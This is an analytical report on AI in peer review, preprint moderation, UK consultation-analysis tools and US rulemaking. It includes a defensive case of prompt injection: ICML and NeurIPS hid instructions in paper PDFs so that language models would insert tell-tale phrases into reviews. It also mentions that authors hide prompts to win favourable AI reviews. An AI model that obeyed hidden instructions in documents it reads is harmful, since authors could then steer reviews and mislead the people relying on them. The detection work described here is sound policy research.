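Human peer review was unreliable before chatbots. *A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem* (Dougherty and Kiesler, 2026) describes a NeurIPS experiment in which two committees reviewed the same 166 papers and disagreed about 43 of them. A different committee would have accepted only about half of the papers that were accepted. A poor AI review could therefore be no worse than the human review it replaced, unless several reviewers of a paper paste in the same model's opinion and share its mistakes.

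Some conference organisers have introduced AI reviewing openly. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, describes a large pilot of AI reviews at the AAAI-26 conference. The survey found good evidence that AI is increasing both the production and the reviewing of papers, and that authors can manipulate AI reviewers. There is much less evidence on how people adapt after a conference brings in new rules.

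### Hidden instructions and rejected papers

The ICML conference banned AI from one of its reviewing tracks in 2026, and its organisers wanted better evidence of violations than a detector provides. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026) explains how they got it. Policy A barred reviewers from using language models at all, while Policy B let them use the models to understand a paper and polish a review. No reviewer who strongly preferred Policy B had to accept Policy A.

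The organisers made a list of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper. They then hid an instruction in the paper's PDF telling language models to include both phrases in their reviews. A person reading the PDF would normally not see the instruction. The chance of picking any particular pair was less than one in ten billion, so a reviewer who wrote without AI was extremely unlikely to use both phrases by accident.

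The organisers found the phrases in 795 reviews, about 1% of the conference's total, from 506 people who had agreed to Policy A. A person checked each one in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was only mentioning it. The organisers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging even one review across the whole of Policy A, whereas Pangram's 1 in 10,000 applies to each document.

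Some authors have to review papers in return for submitting their own. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were such authors, and ICML rejected the 497 papers connected with them, about 2% of all submissions. The organisers deleted the reviews and removed 51 people from the reviewer pool for using AI in more than half of their reviews.

The method has few false positives but probably misses a lot. It catches people who give the whole PDF to a model and paste the answer. Someone could avoid it by rewording the review or removing the instruction, and the trick was public knowledge for almost the whole reviewing period. Models also didn't always follow the instruction, although most did more than 80% of the time in tests. The 1% is therefore a minimum. It can't be compared directly with the 21% at ICLR, because the organisers acted only on Policy A reviews.

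The rejections had consequences for named people, which is part of accountability as Bovens defines it. But the organisers were enforcing a promise not to use AI and said they were not judging the quality of the reviews. The procedure did not penalise careless reviews written without AI, and a co-author who had done nothing wrong could lose a paper.

NeurIPS also hid instructions in its 2026 submissions to enforce a ban on uploading them to chatbots. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer saw the instruction when he converted a paper to a Word document. He assumed the paper's authors had hidden it to get a favourable AI review, as some authors have done, and initially rejected the paper. He withdrew the rejection after finding an instruction in a second paper. The organisers told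 reviewers who noticed the instructions and asked about them not to penalise the authors, but a reviewer who never asked would not have received this advice.

A human reviewer might easily write the phrases that The Transmitter quotes from NeurIPS, such as "The claims of the paper". Unless the organisers required several together, these phrases would be much weaker evidence than ICML's random pairs. Auer objected that such traps treat reviewers as suspects. Nihar Shah, who led the work at ICML, said that researchers there had overwhelmingly supported it because they were tired of reviews pasted from a chatbot.

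### Asking authors to show their work

NeurIPS required authors to write their position papers substantially themselves, using AI only for copy-editing or similar changes, and relied on a detector to check. With the standard windows, 28.2% of the 969 submissions scored 100%, compared with 8.2% the year before. The organisers then used the shorter windows to decide which papers to reject or query. They rejected 178 without a normal right of appeal and asked authors for evidence on another 123.

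The organisers rejected 77 of the 178 on a high score alone. They rejected the others on a lower score combined with other evidence, such as an author's statement that the paper had involved no AI. Combining evidence is sounder than relying on the score alone, if the other evidence is independent of the score. However, the organisers also counted an author's other rejected paper as evidence, and the same detector could have misclassified both papers because of the author's style.

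Before deciding, the organisers tested the detector on passages from ten papers, which they had edited with AI in different ways. It flagged none of the passages with only permitted or borderline AI editing. But they tested only ten passages for each kind of editing, so the real error rate for any one kind could be as high as about a quarter. One wrongly flagged passage would not get a paper rejected, because most of the paper's windows would have to be flagged, though an author with an unusual style may write that way throughout, so the same error could recur across the paper.

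Authors who could appeal had to supply the paper's version history. They had to show that they had developed the substance before AI edited the text, that AI had added nothing substantial, and that they had checked the result. This evidence comes closer than a detector to showing whether a person worked through the argument. But it is hard for honest authors who kept no drafts to provide, and someone could use AI to fake a history. The organisers expect such records to become normal.

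Other organisations concentrate on mistakes. ICLR said it would use detectors to sort suspicious reviews and then rely on area chairs. It also warned that reviewers who posted false claims or invented references could have their own papers rejected. Dougherty and Kiesler report that the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society that publishes research, no longer requires authors to disclose AI use in writing and instead stresses that they are responsible for what they submit. These rules apply equally to errors by people and by AI, but they can't be enforced until someone finds the errors.

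### Limiting submissions at arXiv

ArXiv, which publishes papers before peer review, relies on volunteer moderators to decide whether submissions are suitable. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that it received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Growth averaged about 10% a year over the first eight years and about 40% a year over the next two. The September 2026 submissions produced almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators.

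Boboris attributes part of the increase to AI. Before AI, people could write only so many papers, and moderators intervened only when someone far exceeded that number. On 1 October 2026, arXiv formally limited each person to two submissions a month and three under consideration at once. Boboris describes the limits as temporary while arXiv improves its moderation.

Submissions still set a record the next month, at 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October has one more day than September, and submissions per day rose by only about 1%. Growth may have slowed, but one month is too short to tell. The cap limits only people who would have submitted more than two papers. If most of the increase comes from people who submit one or two, or if co-authors take turns submitting, the total can keep rising. Any per-person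 allowance has this weakness, including the one Naito proposes.

Avasthi (2026), in a post drafted with the help of Claude, objects that the cap ties the pace of published science to how much time volunteers have. Researchers who use AI and automated laboratories may produce more good work than the limit allows, and rejected submissions count towards it. The cap applies regardless of quality, so it excludes a productive team's third paper even when the work is good.

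ArXiv also penalises people for text that nobody appears to have checked. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier that suspension requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". His examples include references to papers that do not exist and a leftover note telling the author to fill in the real experimental numbers. In 2026, arXiv announced that such authors would face a one-year ban, 404 Media reported. An author who left in an invented reference cannot plausibly claim to have checked the paper. But an author who deletes the note and corrects the references will avoid the ban even without reading the argument.

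## Evaluations of AI that reads public consultations

ArXiv can limit how much each person submits, but a government that opens a public consultation invites everyone to reply. The UK government runs about 600 consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses. The Incubator for AI, a team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), has built a tool called Consult to sort the responses. The team has also published evaluations of Consult on real consultations, which few governments have done for similar tools.

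### How Consult sorts responses

DSIT's *Consult*, an official transparency record from May 2025, describes how the tool of that name analyses consultation responses. The tool, which then ran on GPT-4o, handles one consultation question at a time. It first classifies each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal, then lists the topics in each batch of responses, merges similar topics and rewords them neutrally. For a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, the resulting themes might include "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper".

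Officials then approve or edit the themes. Their judgment matters most here, because the rest of the analysis uses these themes. In a Scottish consultation, for example, officials split a theme about all legally protected characteristics into a separate theme for each one. However, they assessed the themes using sample responses that Consult had selected, at first three per theme and later ten. Officials could use the samples to check that a theme made sense, but the samples were less useful for finding missing themes.

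Next, the model assigns each response to one or more themes, without anyone having to read it. A dashboard then shows officials how common each theme is and lets them open the original responses. Whether a person reads a particular response depends on how much checking the department decides to do.

### The Scottish evaluation and the F1 score

*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports the first test on a live consultation. The Scottish Government had asked six questions about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures and received over 2,000 responses. Six officials divided the responses between them and checked every one. They saw each answer with Consult's themes already ticked and changed any ticks they disagreed with.

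The main result was an average F1 score of 0.76 out of 1. F1 combines precision, the share of the themes Consult ticked that the official agreed with, and recall, the share of the official's themes that Consult had ticked. The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose an official thinks an answer raises safety and cost, but Consult ticks only safety. Its one tick is right, so precision is 1. It finds one of the two themes, so recall is 0.5, and F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.67. If Consult had ticked all ten themes on the list, recall would be 1 but precision only 0.2, and F1 would fall to 0.33. A tool therefore can't get a high score by ticking everything.

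Officials left Consult's themes unchanged for 60% of the answers. When they made changes, they added themes about twice as often as they removed them. They spent a median of 23 seconds per answer. Answers that took over a minute averaged 138 words, while those that took under five seconds averaged 12, which suggests that officials were reading the answers.

Makinson and colleagues concluded that the corrections had a negligible effect on how the themes ranked, which matters more to policymakers than exact counts. But on the second question, the corrections reversed the order of two themes, from 318 and 277 answers in Consult's count to 250 and 329. A report based on the uncorrected figures would have named the wrong theme as the most common, though both were prominent in either count.

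Consult was worse at identifying answers that did not fit the list. It used the label "Other" 47 times, whereas officials used it 793 times. Consult had marked about a third of the answers that officials gave this label as giving no reason. Some of the officials' 793 labels were mistakes or were applied to negative answers they did not know how to classify, but others were applied to answers that made points missing from the list.

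When officials went back to these answers, they found that most fitted themes on a longer list that Consult had produced and then condensed. The AI had often identified the point, but it was lost when the list was shortened and edited. The officials thought afterwards they should have changed the AI's themes less. They had also found approving the themes exhausting, partly because they could not edit the list later and felt it had to be perfect.

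### Seeing the AI's labels first

Scoring a tool by how often officials correct its labels may overstate its accuracy, because an official who is unsure can leave a label unchanged. Leaving it unchanged could reflect automation bias, but it could also be reasonable, since two careful people often classify the same answer differently.

The UK Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) suggests how much the test method can affect a tool's score. The department built CAT separately from Consult. CAT had an F1 score of 0.75 when compared with people who had labelled the responses without seeing the AI's labels. It scored 0.93 on live consultations, where people started from the AI's labels and corrected them. The two tests used different questions, so the method may not explain the whole gap. The higher score mainly shows that people accepted the AI's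 labels, and they might not have chosen the same ones themselves.

In an early test of Consult, two policy advisers labelled a set of responses themselves, and a senior colleague supplied the reference answers. Consult matched the senior colleague's themes 62% of the time, compared with 70–73% for the advisers. The advisers matched each other only 62% of the time. Unlike Consult, they also made procedural errors, such as skipping a response, in about 2.5% of cases.

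Later evaluations appear more favourable. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on disability benefits and employment support. 125 reviewers checked 87,738 answers. Agreement was higher between Consult and a reviewer (F1 score 0.816) than between two reviewers (0.710). The Incubator concluded that Consult was at least as good as a human process.

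But the reviewers all started from Consult's labels, which tends to make them agree with Consult more than with each other, whether or not the labels are good. Suppose Consult labels 100 answers, and two reviewers each correct 20 of them, with no overlap. Each reviewer agrees with Consult on 80 answers, but they agree with each other on only 60. This would be true even if all 40 corrections were right. To compare Consult with people fairly, the Incubator would need reviewers who had not seen Consult's labels.

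The evaluation's results for a campaign website also show that the scores can be unstable. In the first round, Consult's F1 scores against two reviewers were about 0.46 and 0.42, and the reviewers scored 0.48 against each other. In the second round, with one reviewer per answer, Consult scored 0.86. The Incubator considered this encouraging, but a score that nearly doubles between rounds may depend heavily on who reviews the answers and what they count as a mistake.

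The evaluation found that Consult performed about equally well on answers from people with and without a disability, which mattered because the consultation was about disability benefits.

### Fifty thousand responses about water

In 2025, the Independent Water Commission, which was reviewing water regulation in England and Wales, received 50,114 responses to its call for evidence. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that the AI tool Consult sorted them in about two hours for £240, and that experts spent 22 hours checking the results. Consult agreed with at least one of two expert teams 83% of the time, while the teams agreed with each other 55% of the time.

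These percentages are not directly comparable, because Consult could match either of two teams, while each team could match only the other. Suppose three equally good human teams label 100 responses. All three agree on 35, and each pair agrees on another 20 that the third team labels differently. Any two teams then agree on 55 responses, but each team matches at least one of the others on 35 + 20 + 20 = 75. A third human team could therefore score 75% on Consult's measure without being any better than the other two.

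The Incubator for AI's *Insights* page gives a closer comparison. Reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 64–69% of responses. This is still higher than the 55% agreement between the two teams, but the reviewers had seen Consult's suggestions. If 64% and 69% are the rates for the two teams, both teams must have kept Consult's themes for about 64 + 69 − 83 = 50% of responses. Almost all of the agreement between the teams would then come from responses where both had accepted Consult's themes.

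The 22 hours of checking work out to about 1.6 seconds per response, enough time to read perhaps half a dozen words. At the Scottish median of 23 seconds, experts would have needed about 320 hours to check every response, and in 22 hours could have checked about 3,400, or 7% of the total. The Independent Water Commission (2025) confirms that it compared the tool's output with human reviewers' work on a sample.

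The average of 1.6 seconds makes the checking look worse than it was in one respect, because some responses were near-copies. Of the roughly 48,000 responses that came through campaigns, 970 followed a single template, which an official needs to read only once. But the two largest campaigns used surveys with open questions, so thousands of people could write their own answers.

Experts who check 1,000 randomly chosen responses can judge whether the themes make sense and estimate the labels' error rate to within about three percentage points. They are much less likely to find a rare but decisive argument. Suppose a retired engineer explains that a common type of valve is causing sewage spills. A random sample of 3,400 responses has a 7% chance of including hers. If ten people had reported the fault, the sample would miss all of them about half the time. Whoever read the response would also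 have to recognise its importance.

The Commission reduced this risk by having policy experts individually read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and environmental groups. These organisations were probably the most likely to provide detailed technical evidence. But how much human attention a response got then depended partly on who sent it and in what form. If the engineer had filled in the online questionnaire as a member of the public, a person might never have read her answer.

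### What agreement with human labels leaves untested

F1 gives every label the same weight, however important it is. Missing the 300th complaint about water bills can lower the score as much as missing the only report of a faulty valve. The benefits evaluation also left rare themes out of its ranking test. Excluding those that appeared in fewer than 5% of answers is sensible for ranking common themes, because small changes in the rare themes' counts could move them several places.

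Reviewers in that evaluation marked 4.5% of answers, more than 3,000, as "None of the above", meaning that the answer made a substantive point the list of themes did not cover. The Incubator took the low percentage as a sign that the list had not missed any common theme, which is probably right. But Consult could not choose "None of the above", so without a reviewer it would have had to give these answers a theme that did not fit or no theme at all.

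Rare points can also disappear when officials write up the results. For example, the Commission's summary of one water question lists the five most common themes from 361 written answers. The fifth appeared in 9% of answers, so a point made by 20 people would not have been listed.

CAT looks for rare themes, which the Department for Transport calls "golden insights". Officials also read a random sample of responses when they review its themes, so they do not rely only on examples chosen by the AI. The department's formula for the sample size aims only for 95% confidence that officials have not missed a main theme. To check whether rare arguments get through, a department could plant a few in an old set of responses and count how many reach the officials who write the report.

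The evaluations do not report how many responses were written by AI, or give separate results for them. Someone could use a chatbot to write the same objection in 100 different ways, and Consult would count all 100 towards the same theme. On the second Scottish question, 80 more responses raising the second most common theme would have made it the most common.

If a chatbot wrote a response, Consult sorted it and no official read it, the exchange would be close to a full AI-to-AI loop. An official would still have approved the themes and would decide how to act on the counts, but nobody would have considered that person's argument. Such cases may already exist, but the evaluations provide no way to identify them. Correct sorting would not make up for what the chatbot left out, such as practical experience, which was mostly missing from the model-written comments in DOCKETBench.

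It is also unknown whether Consult leads to better decisions. Scottish officials said it gave them more time to think about what the responses meant for policy, and the UK government credits it with helping to speed up the decision to abolish the water regulator, Ofwat. In a smaller consultation on digital inclusion, staff still had to read all 800 responses, which suggests that counts of themes were not enough to write the report. A direct test would give one team Consult's output and another team the full set of responses, then compare their recommendations.

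The Department for Transport points out that people sometimes analyse only a sample of the responses to a large consultation, whereas CAT processes all of them. A tool like Consult that labels every response, with some mistakes, may represent the public better than a team that leaves most of them unread.

### How US agency staff use AI on comments

US agencies also use AI to analyse comments, but comparable evaluations of their tools are hard to find. Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) reports concerns that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend.

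Erickson's *AI and Public Comment* reports findings from 26 interviews about environmental rulemaking with staff at federal agencies and at state agencies in Oregon and Washington. Some staff had pasted comments into a chatbot and asked for a summary or a list of themes, and some had compared the results with their own analysis. Others had comment software that summarized submissions or classified their tone.

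One interviewee described using AI as "kind of like an indexing tool" that showed where to look in the letters but did not replace reading them. Using AI this way, the official still reads the original text, but she may miss the unexpected point about the valve if she searches only for subjects she already has in mind. She would also need to read some letters without searching for a particular subject.

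Staff hoped AI would save time, reduce errors and bias, and help them consider the public's views better. They worried it would lose nuance, and that checking its output would take too long. Some expected managers to use any time saved to assign more work instead of letting them do their existing work better. They were also concerned about legal liability, the loss of writing and critical thinking skills, and the difficulty of keeping someone accountable. One did not want to give up human contact with people's concerns to save time. These interviews show what staff think and do, but not how accurate the tools are.

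### The wider rollout

Consult has supported 38 live consultations in 10 departments, according to the UK government's *Innovation and prototyping*. The government plans to offer it to all central departments from 2027, subject to further testing. The UK government's *Consult* (2026), published in July, says demand exceeds capacity and invites teams to join a waiting list. The Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* says the incubator cannot take on new consultations for now.

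Departments will have to decide how much checking to keep. The Scottish officials wanted to stop checking every response, but they did not trust the tool enough to remove human checks entirely. The Department for Transport has made checking CAT's labels optional and recommends that staff spend their time reviewing the themes and interpreting the results. In public discussions with 144 people, participants strongly supported Consult and welcomed its human oversight, so they might not support a version with much less oversight.

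The transparency record acknowledges legal concerns about whether officials who use AI will still properly read and consider all responses. It says there is no appeals process for Consult because the tool makes no decisions, and leaves complaints to each department. But people would probably not know if Consult had put their argument under the wrong theme, so they would be unlikely to complain. DSIT has promised that officials will "always review the themes and how responses are sorted into them" on the dashboard, but has not committed them to reading any particular share of the responses.

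## Case reports from rulemaking

Evidence about AI in US rulemaking comes mostly from journalists, leaked slides and public records requests, so it covers a few cases that attracted attention. None of these cases shows AI writing both the public comments and the agency's replies on the same rule.

### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District voted 7 to 5 against two proposed rules. The district regulates air pollution for 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. The rules would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters and set sales targets for electric ones. The district estimated that they would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. Before the vote, the district received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda attract a handful of comments.

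A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished as Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for advocacy campaigns. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. He did not answer the newspaper's questions about who had paid for it.

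Several of the emails came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. One email thanked the district's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule his own agency had written, according to Takemura in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* A person reading that email can see that something is wrong, but a program that sorts responses by theme, as Consult does, might have counted it as one more objection.

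The emails probably influenced the board, but nobody has shown that they decided the vote. The result would have been reversed if two members had changed sides. Agency insiders told the Times that the emails almost certainly had an effect. Klink said the platform "made the ultimate difference", though he said so in a sponsored article about his own campaign. Board members had other reasons to vote no. Almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances, and many of the 250 or so people who joined the meeting were worried about costs.

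### What five replies can show

Staff contacted 172 people whose names were on the emails and asked whether they had sent them. Five replied. Two said they had, and three knew nothing about the emails.

Unless those three people had forgotten, someone used their names without permission. Five replies are too few to estimate how often this happened. Even if the five were a random sample of everyone named, the share of disowned emails could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%. They weren't a random sample, because 167 people didn't reply. People angry about a forged email may be especially keen to answer, and genuine senders might mistake a message from the district's cybersecurity team for a scam, but people who never existed can't answer. Among the 172, the number of disowned emails could be anywhere from 3 to 170.

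The district rightly said it could not reach a conclusion about the whole batch from its data. Mary Nichols, a former chair of the state's air board, was less cautious. In *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments*, she correctly wrote that a majority of those who responded had disowned the comments, but that majority was three people.

The district could have learned much more from the same 172 names by following up with phone calls and letters. If it had picked the names at random and everyone had answered, it could have estimated the share of forged emails to within about eight percentage points.

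### Forged names and AI drafting

It is also unclear whether AI wrote the emails. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, has denied using AI in this campaign, although he told Takemura that the company offers clients AI tools to personalise messages. He had earlier said that CiviClick contacted more than half a million people from its database. If each supporter sent one email, about one in 25 of those contacted would have had to agree to take part, which is not obviously impossible. Planning Magazine reports that the district examined language patterns and metadata and found the emails suspect, but did not establish that AI had written them.

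Forgery and AI drafting are different problems. A resident who has a chatbot write up her objection, then reads and sends it, has taken part in the consultation, and a board counting objectors can rightly include her. Putting a resident's name on an email she never saw falsifies that count, even if a person wrote the email. AI can make such forgery harder to detect because it can word every email differently and hide their common origin.

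The same confusion arose in the San Francisco Bay Area, where a group called the Common Sense Coalition used Speak4, another platform that advertises AI, in a campaign against local clean air rules. The San Francisco Chronicle found ten people who said they had never sent the emails in their names. Nichols's column originally said that the group had used AI, but the Los Angeles Times corrected this because the coalition says its campaign used none. The correction did not affect the forgery allegation, which did not depend on AI.

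Two county commissioners in North Carolina discovered a similar problem when they replied to emails sent through CiviClick in support of a gas pipeline. The supposed senders did not know what the commissioners were talking about.

In March 2026, California lawmakers asked the state's Attorney General and four district attorneys to investigate the South Coast emails, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). No formal investigation had begun when Takemura reported on the case.

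The legislature moved faster, passing a bill on AI and public participation that the governor signed on 30 September. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) records no votes against it in the final roll calls. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), prohibits knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person submitted something to a government agency. It also states that AI systems do not count as members of the public under several California open-government laws. People may still use AI for their own comments if they send no more than an ordinary person reasonably would.

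The new law applies only when the sender used AI. If CiviClick did not use AI, as it says, the law would not have covered its emails even if every name had been forged, though laws on fraud or identity theft might have. A prosecutor would have to prove that the sender used AI, which is often harder than proving that the person named never agreed.

A confirmation link would address the forgery more directly. The district could email each named person and count the comment only after they clicked the link. Forgers could get around this by supplying addresses they controlled, and some genuine commenters would never click. Carnegie Endowment (2026) also notes that it is difficult to verify at scale which comments come from people. But an agency could allow for missing clicks by checking a random sample more carefully, and the link would work equally well whether a person or an AI wrote the text.

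Confirming who sent a comment matters most when officials care how many comments they receive, as a board that includes elected politicians naturally does. Federal agencies don't have to weigh the number of comments, so forged names should do less damage there. In both cases, confirming the sender doesn't show that anyone has read the comment.

### SweetREX and the default of deletion

The most detailed evidence on the responding side is about a tool called SweetREX. In summer 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk had led, pitched it to the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) as an "AI solution for regulation extermination". The advocacy group Democracy Forward later obtained the slides and instructions through records requests.

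The released documents, *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool*, set out the process. The tool compares each section of HUD's regulations with the underlying statute and recommends keeping or deleting the section. Staff record their views in a spreadsheet, and the tool drafts a proposed rule for lawyers to edit. After the public comments, the tool groups similar comments into arguments and summarises each group. Lawyers merge overlapping groups and select the arguments they want in the final rule. The tool then drafts that rule and emails it to them within minutes.

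According to the slides, agency teams "make all the decisions", and they have real opportunities to do so. Staff can reject any recommendation. The analysis of the comments appears in a tab next to the comments, so a lawyer who doubts a summary can open the originals.

But the instructions make deletion the default. An official who agrees with a recommendation to delete a section selects "AGREE" and has little more to do. If she wants to keep the section, she has to write three or four sentences explaining why, whereas one sentence is enough to delete a section the tool recommends keeping. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people accepted more of an AI's mistakes when rejecting them took extra work, and SweetREX adds that work mainly for people who want to keep a rule.

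Selecting arguments for the final rule is also risky because an agency has to answer every significant objection, including the ones it would prefer to leave out. The tool can omit an objection when it groups the comments, and a lawyer can omit one when she selects arguments.

### How many seconds per comment

FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* reports that, according to the slides, people need about 36 hours to review more than 100,000 comments, or 2.4 hours with SweetREX. Even the 36-hour figure allows only about 1.3 seconds per comment.

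Those totals probably cover more than the comments. A July 2025 Washington Post story, reposted in *DOGE Builds AI Tool* (JL, 2025), described an earlier DOGE presentation which estimated that eliminating 100,000 regulations would take 3.6 million hours, or 36 hours per regulation for the entire process. Cutting 36 hours to 2.4 also matches the 93% saving that DOGE advertised for the whole process. The slide's column for comments gives smaller figures.

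| Source of the estimate | People alone | Time per comment | With AI | Time per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedScoop's totals | 36 hours | 1.3 seconds | 2.4 hours | 0.09 seconds |
| Slide's column for comments | 10 hours | 0.36 seconds | 0.2 hours | 0.007 seconds |

Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026) gives a processing time of under half an hour for 100,000 comments, which fits the 0.2 hours in the second row.

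The estimate for people working alone is unrealistic because it allows a third of a second per comment, and no one can read that fast. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that DOGE's baseline was "wildly incorrect", because reviewing comments often took weeks even for rules the department wanted out quickly. Duplicate comments save time, but 10 hours would be enough only if almost all the comments in a batch were duplicates.

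On a more charitable interpretation, the 100,000 comments might be spread over many sections, since the slide's heading refers to average hours per regulatory section. DOGE claimed its tool had handled 1,083 sections at HUD. If the comments covered all of those, people would have had about six and a half minutes per comment working alone, which is reasonable, and about eight seconds with AI. On either interpretation, the tool saves time because people stop reading most of the comments.

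### Documented uses and plans

SweetREX's method for handling comments may never have been used on a real rule. Three HUD employees told the Post that an AI tool had reviewed hundreds of lines of regulations, perhaps more than 1,000, and suggested edits or deletions. One of them said the tool had misread the text in several places and wrongly flagged regulations as going beyond the law. These accounts concern the first stage, when staff decide what to delete. FedScoop's source could not tell whether HUD had written or rescinded any rule based on the tool's suggestions, and the tool is not on HUD's published list of its AI systems.

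DOGE also claimed that AI had written all of the deregulations at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, but the Post could not confirm that the bureau had used it. DOGE has since disbanded. The flood of deregulation it forecast for autumn 2025 had not arrived by 2026, when Ascher and Lewis assessed the proposal in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*.

The Department of Transportation plans to use AI to draft regulations. At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told staff that Google's Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing them. The document Gemini produced there seemed to lack the text of the regulation itself. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, later said that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that a rule should be ready for White House review within 30 days of the first idea. "We want good enough," he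 said, according to meeting notes that ProPublica obtained. One staff member said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was unpublished at the time.

Drafting rules with AI could affect how the department answers comments, although ProPublica's report does not describe AI writing the answers. An official who has spent months on a proposal knows why it contains each requirement and which alternatives her team rejected. If Gemini wrote the proposal in 20 minutes, she may have to work out the reasons for a requirement when a commenter questions it. The department has also lost more than 100 lawyers since January 2025.

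The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has said it may use AI to help read and respond to comments on some rules, according to *How EPA could use AI in the endangerment repeal* (Chemnick 2025). Another EPA statement, quoted by Ascher and Lewis, describes a narrower role in which AI helps sort and categorise comments, and "human supervision and input are still required throughout comment processing". Neither statement identifies a rule for which the agency used AI in this way or explains how much of each comment a person reads.

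### What the law asks of the person who decides

A court can set aside a federal rule that it finds "arbitrary" or "capricious", but not merely because it would have chosen a different rule. Under the leading Supreme Court case, *State Farm* (1983), a rule can fail because the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend, ignored an important aspect of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence or is implausible. The agency must also address significant comments, which are roughly those that could change the outcome if they are right. The agency can ignore insults and give a single response to 10,000 copies of the same letter.

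These rules test the agency's explanation, but two older cases concern the official who makes the decision. In the 1930s, the Secretary of Agriculture set maximum fees for firms that sold livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The firms alleged that he had signed the order without hearing or reading the evidence. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that this would breach their right to a full hearing, because "the one who decides must hear". The Secretary's staff could sift and analyse the evidence for him, but he had to consider it himself.

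The dispute returned to the Court in 1941, after the firms' lawyers had questioned the Secretary under oath about how thoroughly he had studied the record and what he had discussed with his staff. In *United States v. Morgan*, the Court said he should never have had to answer, just as a judge does not have to answer questions about how he reached a ruling. In 1971 the Court allowed such questions mainly when challengers make a strong showing of bad faith or the official has left no formal findings to review.

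The first *Morgan* case therefore imposes a duty on officials, and the second removes the most direct way to prove that they neglected it. The reach of the 1936 rule is also uncertain, because it arose from a formal hearing about rates and most modern rules go through notice and comment. Ascher and Lewis cite an appeals court that came close to applying the same idea to comments, warning that relying on "severely skewed staff summaries" might breach the duty to consider them. An AI summary could be skewed in the same way, but a challenger would first have to obtain it.

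### Could a court tell that nobody had read the comments?

Suppose HUD proposes to stop requiring landlords to test carbon monoxide alarms every year. A fire officer objects that one common alarm model loses sensitivity after five years, and attaches test results. The agency's AI files her comment under "general safety concerns" and replies that other laws protect tenants. She would have a good chance of winning in court by showing that HUD never addressed her results.

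If the AI instead wrote two plausible paragraphs about the test results, the court would probably find nothing wrong, even if no official had opened her comment. Judges treat a written answer as evidence that someone thought about the comment. AI weakens that evidence, much as it weakens a cover letter, because it can write the answer without anyone having thought about it. Aida, in *Ticking the Boxes*, argues that a heavily automated process might even look more responsive than usual, because AI can answer more comments in more detail.

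Fabricated citations and misquoted comments would be easier for a court to detect, and agencies can't quietly correct them later. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* (2025) points out that an agency must usually defend the reasoning it published with the rule, so even a small error could bring the rule down. The group supports deregulation and welcomes using AI to find rules to cut, but it too asks whether AI-drafted replies reviewed by a staff member amount to meaningful consideration.

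Challengers might also learn what happened from sources outside the official record. The SweetREX slides came from records requests. A lawsuit over cancelled humanities grants revealed that DOGE staff had asked ChatGPT to judge, in fewer than 120 characters each, whether the grants involved diversity programmes. Similar evidence about a rule might persuade a court to allow questions about how officials reached their decision, but it may surface years later or never.

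No US court appears to have decided whether an agency that delegated the review of public comments to AI had considered them. The lack of rulings doesn't show that agency staff read every comment. Few rules that agencies are known to have drafted with AI have reached a court, and a challenger who doesn't know that AI wrote the replies has no reason to raise the issue.

### Disclosing the prompts

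The simplest way to find out how agencies use AI in rulemaking is to require them to disclose it. Ascher's *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* describes a tactic that needs no new law. His organisation, Governing for Impact, submitted a comment on a proposed rule about federal employment, asking whether the agency had used AI to write the rule. It also asked for the product's name, the prompts and the outputs, and asked what staff did with the outputs and how they checked them.

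Ascher argues that the law already requires agencies to disclose the important facts behind a proposed rule and to explain the assumptions and methods of any computer model they rely on. He concedes that these requirements may not cover every use of AI. They fit a model that predicts the effects of a rule better than one that summarises letters. But he argues that the agency would at least have to give a reasoned answer to the request.

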